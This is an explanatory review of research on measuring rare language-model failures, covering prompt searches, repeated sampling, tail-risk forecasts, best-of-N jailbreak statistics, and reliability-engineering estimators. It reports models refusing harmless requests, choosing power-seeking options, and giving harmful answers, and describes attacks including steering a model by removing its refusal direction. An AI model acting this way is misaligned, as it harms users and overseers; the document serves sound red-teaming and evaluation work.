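*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw et al., 2026) describes a larger collection from the same lab, containing over 175,000 conversations with six newer open-weight models. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped the prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, then sampled many answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of answers and others nearly every time. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet know why.

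Rahn and colleagues mainly object that the failures found by searches of this kind may depend on exact wording. Murray and colleagues tested this on prompts from their own search tool, which combines attributes similarly to QCI. They reworded each of the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was usually in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than before the rewording. Those failures therefore fill regions of the input space rather than tiny pockets around single sentences. Haiku's different responses to "true" and "correct" show that such a region can still have a sharp boundary.

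### How innocent the requests are

Some of the requests in these studies partly invite the violation. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested staging accidents for insurance fraud when asked for business ideas in the "grey market" for cars. Rahn and colleagues point out that a grey market is unofficial but legal, although many people use the term more loosely and the model may have too. Llama-3.1-8B wrote sexist and racist advertisements when asked to portray the attitudes of the 1950s authentically, which is arguably what the user wanted. In *WeirdChat*, a model called Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who had asked about grout cleaner. The prompt described scrubbing on hands and knees and "getting so dirty", which could be read as innuendo.

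Other violations are debatable. Claude Sonnet 4 broke a rule against claiming a life history by recalling its childhood in a casual Chinese essay about the Spring Festival, but a person who asks for such an essay may well expect it in the first person. Llama wrote timelines predicting that AI will rule, but predicting this in speculative writing is different from recommending it.

In what may be Rahn and colleagues' clearest example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked "what are the roles of each family member" and described the father as the provider and decision-maker and the mother as the caregiver and homemaker. This plain question doesn't call for a stereotype, and people could easily ask it.

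A search for high scores will find the automated judge's mistakes as well as the model's. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. They had people review the results, revised the judge's instructions wherever it disagreed with the reviewers, and repeated this until the two agreed consistently. Li and colleagues instead used Llama-3.1-8B both to answer the prompts and to judge the answers. In one of their successes, the prompt was narrated by someone turning into a vampire, and the model replied with invented facts about vampire saliva. The judge counted this as a false belief about vampires, but the reply reads more like a story.

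Murray and colleagues' results need similar care. For example, they report that 100% of their search's outputs for refusals by Haiku 4.5 were real violations, but these outputs were only the 75 worst cases the search kept from many thousands of requests. The result shows that Haiku sometimes refuses harmless requests, but not how often.

### From a failing category to a share of failures

A category's share of all failures depends on its local failure rate and on how often users send requests that fit it. Suppose one request in 100,000 fits the Paris category and 29% of the answers to those requests are bad, while all other requests fail once in 10,000. Out of a million requests, the category would produce about three failures and everything else about 100. The category would need to make up about one request in 2,900 to account for half of the failures.

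Rahn and colleagues' dataset could give a first estimate of this frequency. A category that makes up one request in 100,000 should contain about 14 of their 1.4 million messages. But they did not report such counts, and people whose chats end up in public datasets may use models differently from other people. The dataset also contains only opening messages, so it can't be used to study failures that develop later in a conversation.

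The failure rate may also differ in real use because many products put a system prompt, standing instructions from the developer, before the user's message. When Murray and colleagues repeated their search on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts, the failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce. Tests without the system prompt would therefore overstate how often people using Anthropic's own app see these failures.

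Schwettmann acknowledges that investigator agents do not show how likely their situations are in the real world, and suggests either measuring behaviour on real user data or simulating users realistically. Transluce has since simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Researchers can use a simulation like this to compare models, but they decide how often each situation comes up.

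Researchers at Stanford built DelusionEval, a test in which other models continue a section of a real user's chat. Every model they tested was less likely than the chatbots in the original chats to encourage delusions, flatter the user or help with harmful plans, but very few of the rates were zero. The test uses the user's real words, but the user wrote them in reply to a different model and might have written something else to the new one.

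These chats are also unlikely to be typical. In another study of real conversations, Stanford researchers found 69 messages in which participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Long conversations like these may contain many failures that searches sending only a single message cannot find.

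To learn what share of failures comes from each category, someone with access to a service's logs would need to judge a random sample of conversations, then group the failures by what the requests have in common. This takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 100,000 answers contains about ten bad ones. An automated judge with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would also flag about 100 good answers, so people would have to check every flag.

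Ten failures would also be too few to reveal most categories. A category search could supply candidates, and the auditors could then count the logged requests that fit each one without needing to observe any failures. Multiplying that count by the failure rate on those logged requests would give the number of failures the category contributes to the total. None of the searches described here has taken this last step, so they show that ordinary requests can cause serious failures, but not what fraction of failures they cause.

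## Failures that occur on only some answers to the same prompt

In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) asked Llama-3-8B 1,000 times whether they could ignore a court summons in a civil lawsuit, and six answers wrongly said yes. Of 1,000 answers about taking a dangerous overdose of a common painkiller, 17 approved it. An auditor who asked each question once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

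The answers vary because a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chance that the court summons prompt produces this failure, called its elicitation probability, is about 0.6%. The local failure rate in any part of the input space is the average elicitation probability of the prompts users send from that part.

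The wrong answers were also ordinary text. In the six answers about the summons, a typical token had a probability of about 50%. Bell and Fonseca explain that only the first few words of a wrong answer, such as "Yes, it's okay", may be unlikely. Once the model has produced them, the rest follows naturally.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose a spread-out model fails once in a million answers on every prompt. A pocket model always fails on one prompt in a million and never fails on any other. Over a million random queries, each model has the same chance of failing at least once:

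1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Only the pocket model's failures are concentrated on a particular prompt, so its developers can search for that prompt and repair the model's response to it. The spread-out model is equally likely to fail on every prompt. If 1% of its use is at the edge of the input distribution, 1% of its failures will be there too, so searching the edge first doesn't help find them.

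A tester who has seen one failure can tell these models apart by sending the same prompt again. The pocket model will fail every time, while the spread-out model will almost certainly give a good answer. In general, if p is the elicitation probability of a random prompt, the chance that a prompt that has just produced a failure will produce another is the average of p² divided by the average of p.

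Some tests remove this randomness with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses it so that the probability of failure depends only on the prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does the same, and distinguishes its approach from work that measures the randomness in answers to a fixed prompt. A greedy test would find the pocket model's bad prompt if it included that prompt, but would probably find no failures in the spread-out model.

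### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one greedy answer per request. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and sampled 10,000 more, then used another model to judge whether each answer was harmful.

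| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the greedy test, but ten percentage points separate them after 10,000 answers.

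The judge's mistakes could inflate the right-hand column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if the model never failed. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, since a false alarm rate of 1 in 50,000 would account for all of that model's 17.9%. But the other models word their refusals differently, so the judge may have made more mistakes on them.

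Testers may not need thousands of answers per prompt to see much of the rise in successful jailbreaks. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), a substantial part of that rise occurred as the number of sampled answers went from small to moderate.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the scale of use makes events that nobody saw during development likely to become prominent after release. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast them from a small evaluation. They forecast three quantities:

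- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among a given number of queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once.

The table applies these measures to a million queries. It includes an intermediate model that can fail on only one prompt in 1,000, and fails on those prompts once in 1,000 answers.

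| | Spread-out model | Intermediate model | Pocket model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 100% if the bad prompt comes up, otherwise 0 |
| Behaviour frequency, with a threshold of 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Chance that a prompt which failed fails again | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

All three models have the same aggregate risk, so a developer who knows only that number can't tell whether there are bad prompts to look for. Jones and colleagues found high aggregate risk in practice even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

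Their forecast of worst-query risk works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, which is 1/1,000 for the highest and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line, and extend it to a smaller fraction, such as 1/100,000.
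5. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The conversion in step 2 matters because a straight line through the probabilities themselves could rise above 1. The scores have no upper or lower limit, so any point on a line through them converts back into a valid probability.

Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set is 10⁻⁶, the highest is 10⁻⁴, and the scores between them form a straight line on the scale that Jones and colleagues use. Going from the top ten queries to the top one makes the fraction of queries ten times smaller and shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line means that the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with every further factor of ten.

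| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 evaluation queries would almost certainly see no failures. The forecast still predicts that a million queries will include one that fails in about 7% of its answers. It can do so because elicitation probabilities measure how likely each query is to produce a failure.

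### Why the line should be straight

Jones and colleagues base the straight line on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the values came from. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the probability of exceeding a score x is roughly

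e^(−(x − μ)/β)

where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of this probability is −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

The theory doesn't determine which of the three distributions applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where a model's average error in predicting text falls according to a power law as training continues. They argue that taking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it may follow a similar law.

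This makes the Gumbel distribution worth trying but doesn't prove that it is right. The line would eventually overestimate the risk if the scores had an upper limit, and would underestimate it if very high scores were more common than in a Gumbel tail. The theory also applies only far into the tail, and the top ten of 100 or 1,000 queries may not be far enough.

### How accurate the forecasts were

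Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

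The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report 86% in their summary, but that figure applies only to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

The method is compared with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

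| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline depends mostly on typical queries, which may reveal little about the worst ones. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

An average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But many of the true probabilities were extremely small, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

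Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence that contained the answer, because this can be computed directly from a model's token probabilities. Angell and colleagues criticise this shortcut, since a model can reveal the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues avoided it in a smaller test, where they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no evaluation prompt failed more than half the time but a later prompt did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

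The researchers also tested inputs that were not attacks. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined results from ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

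### What the forecasts can miss

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation, but attacks and ordinary use both change over time. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would make it less vulnerable to these changes.

The forecasts also depend on only ten scores, so a few unusual queries can change the slope of the line. The tests covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would need to forecast for one million times as many.

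The forecast would fail for the pocket model even if the distribution never changed. An evaluation of 1,000 random queries has a 0.1% chance of including the bad prompt. Every other prompt has an elicitation probability of zero, so there is nothing to extrapolate from. The forecast works only if some evaluation queries show a weaker form of the same problem.

Real use may contain many such pockets because it mixes very different kinds of requests. In the experiments on dangerous substances, one model generated all the prompts for a given question from one set of instructions, so the prompts were probably much more alike than the queries a real service receives.

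Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast for 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. They measured 30% of them and accurately predicted how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given elicitation probability. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups, which makes the test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

### Searching among the answers

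Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, keep a harmful request fixed and search among the model's possible answers, whereas most red teaming varies the prompt. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being a failure, 64 independent answers have about a 47% chance of including at least one.

Plain repetition wastes effort because most of the answers are nearly identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues therefore developed a method that discards similar answers before the model has finished writing them. To end up with 16 answers, it works like this:

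1. Start 1,024 answers, but generate only the first 64 tokens of each.
2. Keep 256 that differ from one another in meaning but are still fluent, and extend each by 64 tokens.
3. Keep 64 of these in the same way, and extend each by 128 tokens.
4. Keep 16, and finish them with up to 256 more tokens.

The method compares meanings using the model's internal representations, so it needs access to them. The selection does not use a harmfulness judge, so the search can keep kinds of failure that a judge might not recognise.

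Hajra and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models on 100 requests from each of four collections. They compared their method with plain sampling and with diverse beam search, an older method that penalises answers for using the same words as each other. The table gives the average share of requests that received at least one unsafe answer.

| Method | 16 finished answers | 64 finished answers |
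| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% |
| Their method | 83% | 96% |

Plain sampling of 1,024 full answers reached about 97%, so the new method came close with far fewer answers for people to read.

The table overstates the saving in computation, though, because the method also generates many answers that it later drops. Its 64 finished answers require about as many tokens as 208 plain ones. With 208 answers, plain sampling would probably succeed on between 70% and 97% of requests. Even so, the method took only 8% to 29% of the computation needed for 1,024 full answers.

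The unsafe answers that the search found were also useful for training. Later attacks succeeded 24% of the time against a model trained to avoid them, compared with 36% when the training answers came from plain sampling and 41% when they came from diverse beam search.

The method works partly because unsafe answers tend to resemble one another. Hajra and colleagues mapped 1,024 answers to each of three harmful requests, again using the model's internal representations. Most of the unsafe answers formed compact clusters away from the refusals, with some overlap. So failures can cluster among the possible answers even when no prompt stands out.

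A search for varied answers doesn't show how often the failures occur, or which kind is most common. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for the harder task of producing failures in the same proportions as the original model would. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat simply collecting real failures by ordinary sampling and training a copy of the model on them. When failures are rare, this approach needs many samples to find enough of them.

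### How unevenly the risk is spread

Real models fall somewhere between the spread-out model and the pocket model. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the spread for 159 harmful requests, using three automated attacks on two models and 10,000 attempts per request. Each attempt generated a new hostile prompt and a new answer, so the measured probabilities describe a request under attack rather than one fixed prompt.

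They modelled the success probabilities with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameters, α and β, determine how much the requests differ. The average chance of success is α/(α + β). After one success on a request, the chance that another attempt at it succeeds is (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). If all requests were equally vulnerable, the two chances would be the same. The middle columns below were calculated from the fitted values using these formulas.

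| Attack and model | Average success per attempt | Success after one success on the same request | Requests broken within 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model adds a string (GPT-4.1-mini) | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Reasoning model rewrites the request (GPT-4.1-mini) | 20% | 34% | 99.97% |
| Random changes to letters (GPT-4.1-mini) | 15% | 39% | 93% |
| Random changes to letters (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5% | 11% | 98% |

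The added strings work best on a single attempt but succeed on the fewest requests over 1,000 attempts. They mostly succeed on the same requests again and again, so more attempts add little. Against the same model, random changes to letters succeed less often per attempt but work on a wider range of requests, and they overtake the added strings at 15 attempts.

This spread also makes small tests misleading. A request that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing in all of the first 100, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. When Feng and colleagues used the success rates from 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000, the predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, partly because requests with no success in the first 100 got a predicted rate of zero. Using the fitted curves reduced the error to 1.7 points. The Beta distribution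 fit nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge well. In the others, the fit was borderline or too many requests had success probabilities near 0 or 1.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this pattern mathematically. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, the success rate can improve much more slowly, following a power law. The paper proves that this happens if and only if the distribution of success probabilities across problems follows a power law near zero, which means there are enough very hard problems to slow the average improvement.

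Elicitation probabilities also vary between different wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to create jailbreaks, and estimated each version's elicitation probability by importance sampling. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. When asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it had a 19% chance. This was the worst of the 25 versions, but its wording is fairly ordinary.

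Murray and colleagues found much smaller changes when they reworded failing prompts. But they started with prompts that already failed often, whereas most of the requests Angell and colleagues reworded rarely drew harmful answers.

Such wide variation concentrates failures in a small share of prompts, even if no prompt causes a failure every time. Suppose elicitation probabilities are spread evenly over the six orders of magnitude between one in a million and one. Only a sixth of the prompts would have probabilities above 10%, but they would cause 90% of the failures. Testers would have good reason to look for these prompts, which could be anywhere in the input space.

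These measurements mostly cover harmful requests and attacks. Ordinary requests may show a different pattern, because most of them have a negligible chance of failing. Developers with access to a service's logs could check this by resending prompts that produced bad answers. If a random sample of 100,000 answers contained ten bad ones, sending each of those ten prompts another 100 times would require only 1,000 more answers. If most of the prompts failed repeatedly, there would be bad prompts to find and repair. If hardly any did, the failures would be spread across many prompts that each rarely fail, and a search for bad prompts would miss most of the failures.

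## Estimating rare failures by steering the samples

An auditor has to see some failures before resending the prompts that caused them, and a random sample may contain none if failures are very rare. Engineers who design bridges and tall buildings have the same problem, and each of their tests may be a long computer simulation. If a system fails with probability p, an estimate of p from N random tests has a typical relative error of about 1/√(Np). According to Zuev's *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% therefore takes a million simulations.

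Reliability engineers have developed ways to steer their tests towards failures and then correct their estimates for the steering. These methods can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but they rely on an assumption about where the failures lie, usually some version of the edge assumption.

### The most probable failure point

Engineers often start by rescaling the input variables so that each one independently follows a standard normal distribution. An input's probability density then depends only on its distance from the centre, so the failing input with the highest density is the one nearest the centre. Engineers call it the most probable failure point, or design point.

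In one of Zuev's examples, a system has two inputs and fails when their sum exceeds 9. The nearest failing point is where both inputs equal 4.5, at a distance of 6.36 from the centre. The first-order reliability method replaces the true boundary of the failure region with a straight line through this point. The probability of falling beyond the line is Φ(−β), where β is the distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is about 1 in 10 billion. The method is exact in this example because the true boundary is straight. The calculation for image classifiers under random noise used the same formula in reverse, to convert an error rate into a distance.

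This method needs only enough simulations to find the most probable failure point. It assumes that the boundary is nearly flat there and that the engineer has found every such point that matters. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) discusses a system that fails when the product of its two inputs is too large. This happens when both are very high or both are very low, so there are two most probable failure points. The boundary curves away from the centre, so approximating it with a straight line at each point would overstate the probability of a very rare failure by about 41%. A correction for curvature removes this error, but an engineer who found only one of the points would still miss half of the failures.

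### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers draw inputs from a different distribution, q, under which failures are more common, and give each failure a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of samples, h(xᵢ) is 1 if input xᵢ fails and 0 otherwise, and p is the real input distribution. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as common as it is under p, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

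Suppose a system has one standard normal input and fails whenever that input is above 4, so its probability of failure is 0.0000317. Engineers could centre their samples on 4 instead of 0, so that about half of them fail. A failure at 4 gets a weight of about 0.00034, because the new distribution makes such inputs about 3,000 times as common. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is about 2%. Plain sampling would need about 70 million samples for the same accuracy.

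The estimate is correct on average as long as the new distribution can produce every failing input. But a failing input that comes up once in a trillion samples meets this condition, even though it will practically never appear in a test. The method therefore works well only if the engineers steer the samples towards all the failures that contribute much to the total failure rate.

### Subset simulation

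Subset simulation doesn't require engineers to know where the failures are. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, as when someone works out the chance of ten heads in a row by multiplying ten probabilities of one half. It does need a score for how close each input came to failure, such as how far a roof moved in an earthquake. A typical version works like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 random inputs and rank them by score.
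2. Keep the top 100, and set a threshold just below their scores. About 10% of all inputs exceed it.
3. Make random changes to these 100 inputs to produce 900 more that also exceed the threshold. A rule for accepting changes keeps the inputs in their natural proportions.
4. Rank these 1,000 inputs, keep the top 100, and set a higher threshold. Repeat until at least 10% of the inputs fail.
5. Multiply together a factor of 10% for each threshold and the final fraction that fails.

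For the system that fails when two inputs sum to more than 9, Zuev used nine thresholds and 9,100 simulations. The estimated failure probability was 1.58 in 10 billion, compared with a true value of about 1 in 10 billion. Plain sampling would need 10 billion simulations on average to produce one failure.

The method assumes that inputs scored as close to failure lead to the failures that matter, and Breitung constructed a system where they do not. The system is like a machine with two parts, each under its own load. Part A keeps more than half of its safety margin until its load reaches 3.5, then fails at 4. Part B loses most of its margin by a load of 2 but does not fail until 5. If both loads are standard normal, part A causes about 99% of failures. But at the intermediate thresholds, nearly all the inputs that look close to failure strain part B, so the samples tend to gather there. If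 a run keeps no samples that lead to part A's failures, its estimate of the failure probability will be about 110 times too low. In *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022), 77 runs on a function of this kind missed the area around the most probable failure point and 23 reached it.

Steered sampling can also miss failure regions as important as the ones it finds. When Breitung tried subset simulation on a system with four equally likely failure regions, only 9 of 50 runs found all four.

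### Crashes in a driving simulation

Developers of automated vehicles use these methods because serious crashes are too rare to measure by ordinary driving. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a car that automatically follows one driven by a human. The human's acceleration changes at random every four seconds for a minute, so 15 normally distributed numbers describe each run. The cars never collided in 10,000 plain simulations.

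The researchers first used a simpler form of importance sampling to collect runs with and without crashes. They trained a neural network on these runs to outline the set of inputs that cause a crash. Then they searched each part of the outline for its most probable point and sampled around all the points they found, 42 in one version of the test. They calculated that about 1,000 simulations, taking less than seven minutes, would be enough to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. Plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

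They sampled around every point because missing one can lead to a dangerous underestimate. In a simpler test with two failure regions, importance sampling centred on only one of them gave about half the true probability, with a reported relative error below 5%. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) points out that the results look the same as they would if the failure set were smaller, so the engineer has no reason to suspect a problem.

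Arief and colleagues proved that their method gives a valid upper bound on the failure probability, but only if every input more extreme than a failing one also fails. This condition is stronger than step 2 of the edge argument, which requires only that failure becomes more likely towards the edge. It is plausible for a lead driver who brakes harder and harder, though the researchers describe the car-following test as only close to meeting it. It does not hold when failures form a pocket, because some inputs more extreme than those in the pocket do not fail.

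### A pocket that outweighs the tail

Suppose the system with one standard normal input still fails whenever the input is above 4, but now also fails when it falls in a pocket of width 0.0001 around 0.5. An input lands in the pocket with probability 0.0000352, slightly more than the 0.0000317 for the whole tail above 4, so the true failure probability is 0.0000669. The pocket accounts for 53% of the failures, even though only about one in 9,700 inputs between 0 and 1 fails, compared with every input above 4.

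Importance sampling centred on 4 hits the pocket about once in 11.5 million samples, about 400 times less often than plain sampling. An engineer who runs 10,000 steered samples will almost certainly miss it and report a risk of about 0.0000317, give or take 2%. That is less than half the true risk, and running the test again would very probably give a similar estimate.

About one run in 1,150 hits the pocket. The failure it finds has a weight of about 400, which raises the estimate to 4%, or 600 times the true value. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, but an engineer who saw one would probably take it for a mistake.

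The other methods do no better. If engineers score each input by its size, subset simulation sets its first threshold near 1.28 and then samples only above it. Its first 1,000 samples have about a 3.5% chance of including one in the pocket. For the first-order method, the most probable failure point is in the pocket, because 0.5 is much nearer the centre than 4. An engineer who found that point and assumed that everything beyond it fails would estimate a failure probability of 31%, about 4,600 times too high.

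The standard remedy is to draw some of the samples from the real distribution. If half come from the real distribution, p, and half from the one centred on 4, q, the weight of a failure is p/(½p + ½q), which can never exceed 2, so a single hit on the pocket can no longer raise the estimate to 4%. The table shows the drawbacks of this mixture.

| | All samples centred on 4 | Half centred on 4, half plain | All plain |
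| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average samples per hit on the pocket | 11.5 million | 57,000 | 28,000 |
| Samples needed to measure the tail to within 10% | 450 | 1,000 | 3.2 million |
| Samples needed to measure the total to within 10% | 320 million | 1.6 million | 1.5 million |

Mixing roughly doubles the number of samples needed to measure the tail, but that is still about 1/3,000 of the number needed with plain sampling. Measuring the total, however, takes about as many samples as plain sampling does, because nothing steers the samples towards the pocket.

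With a budget of 10,000, the mixture still misses the pocket about 84% of the time, but it lets the engineers put a limit on what they may have missed. If none of about 5,000 plain samples fails outside the tail, they can be 95% confident that such failures have a probability below 0.0006. That limit is 19 times the estimate for the tail, so it is much less reassuring than a 2% error bar, but it gives a more accurate picture of the uncertainty.

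### Small transformers with a known answer

The same trade-off appears when researchers apply these methods to language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) used them to estimate how often a random input would make a transformer with one, two or four layers choose a particular next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and ran about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true values. Each method was then limited to the equivalent of 65,536 inputs.

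One of the importance sampling methods takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step it replaces one token, using the model's gradient to favour replacements that raise the target token's score. Inputs close to producing the target are sampled more often as a result, and the importance weights correct the estimate for this oversampling.

They also tested activation extrapolation, which does not need to find any failing inputs. One version takes the model's logits, its scores for every possible next token, on a sample of ordinary inputs. It splits each set of logits into the part along one direction important for the target token and the rest. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input, and counts how often the target token scores highest. A sample of 65,536 inputs gives 4.3 billion combinations.

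For example, suppose the target needs an unusual value in each part, and each value occurs in one input in 10,000. The sample would contain about seven inputs with each value but probably none with both. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations would have both, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million if the two parts vary independently. If the two values tend to occur together or exclude each other, the estimate will be wrong.

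Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling needs a way to approach the failures gradually. Suppose a model fails only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that looks random, starts with 40 zeros in binary. Changing the input slightly changes the hash completely, so a search can't get closer in small steps. Someone who understood the mechanism could still put the probability of failure at 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, without finding an example.

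Activation extrapolation is an early attempt at this kind of reasoning, but it can also miss a pocket of failures. If a secret password makes a model sharply raise a score that otherwise barely changes, a sample of ordinary inputs will not include that rise, and recombining the logits will not create it.

### Long answers to random prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies subset simulation to much larger models. It uses a small language model to turn 200 normally distributed numbers into a 40-token prompt, and scores the answer by its length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and finally the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching the target was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate used 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with that many would have produced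 only about one answer that long.

The method's average estimates agreed well with plain sampling in four comparisons on open-weight models, but nobody has checked it on much rarer events. The probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts. When the researchers changed the small model that generates the prompts, the estimate for one NVIDIA model fell from 55% to 0.9%. They warn that these figures do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

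Length is a convenient score because an answer can be halfway to 20,000 tokens. Other failures may have no such intermediate stage. If one prompt causes endless repetition but all similar prompts get short answers, the method will find the failure only if it happens to sample that exact prompt.

### Steering a model towards bad answers

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and apply importance sampling to the answers. They measured elicitation probabilities by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the same model:

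1. Compare the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing.
2. Partly remove this direction while the model writes, so that it refuses less often.
3. Bring the altered model closer to the original, either by mixing their probabilities at each token or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens.
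4. Sample answers, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Letting the original model take over fits Bell and Fonseca's observation that only the first few words of a wrong answer may be improbable. Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer and how much to mix. Harmful answers stay rare if they steer too little, but if they steer too much, the altered model writes answers that the original would hardly ever give, and the estimate depends on a few answers with large weights.

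The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often a model invented facts or flattered the user when asked harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. It saved the most samples when these behaviors were rare. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside auditors cannot use it on most commercial models.

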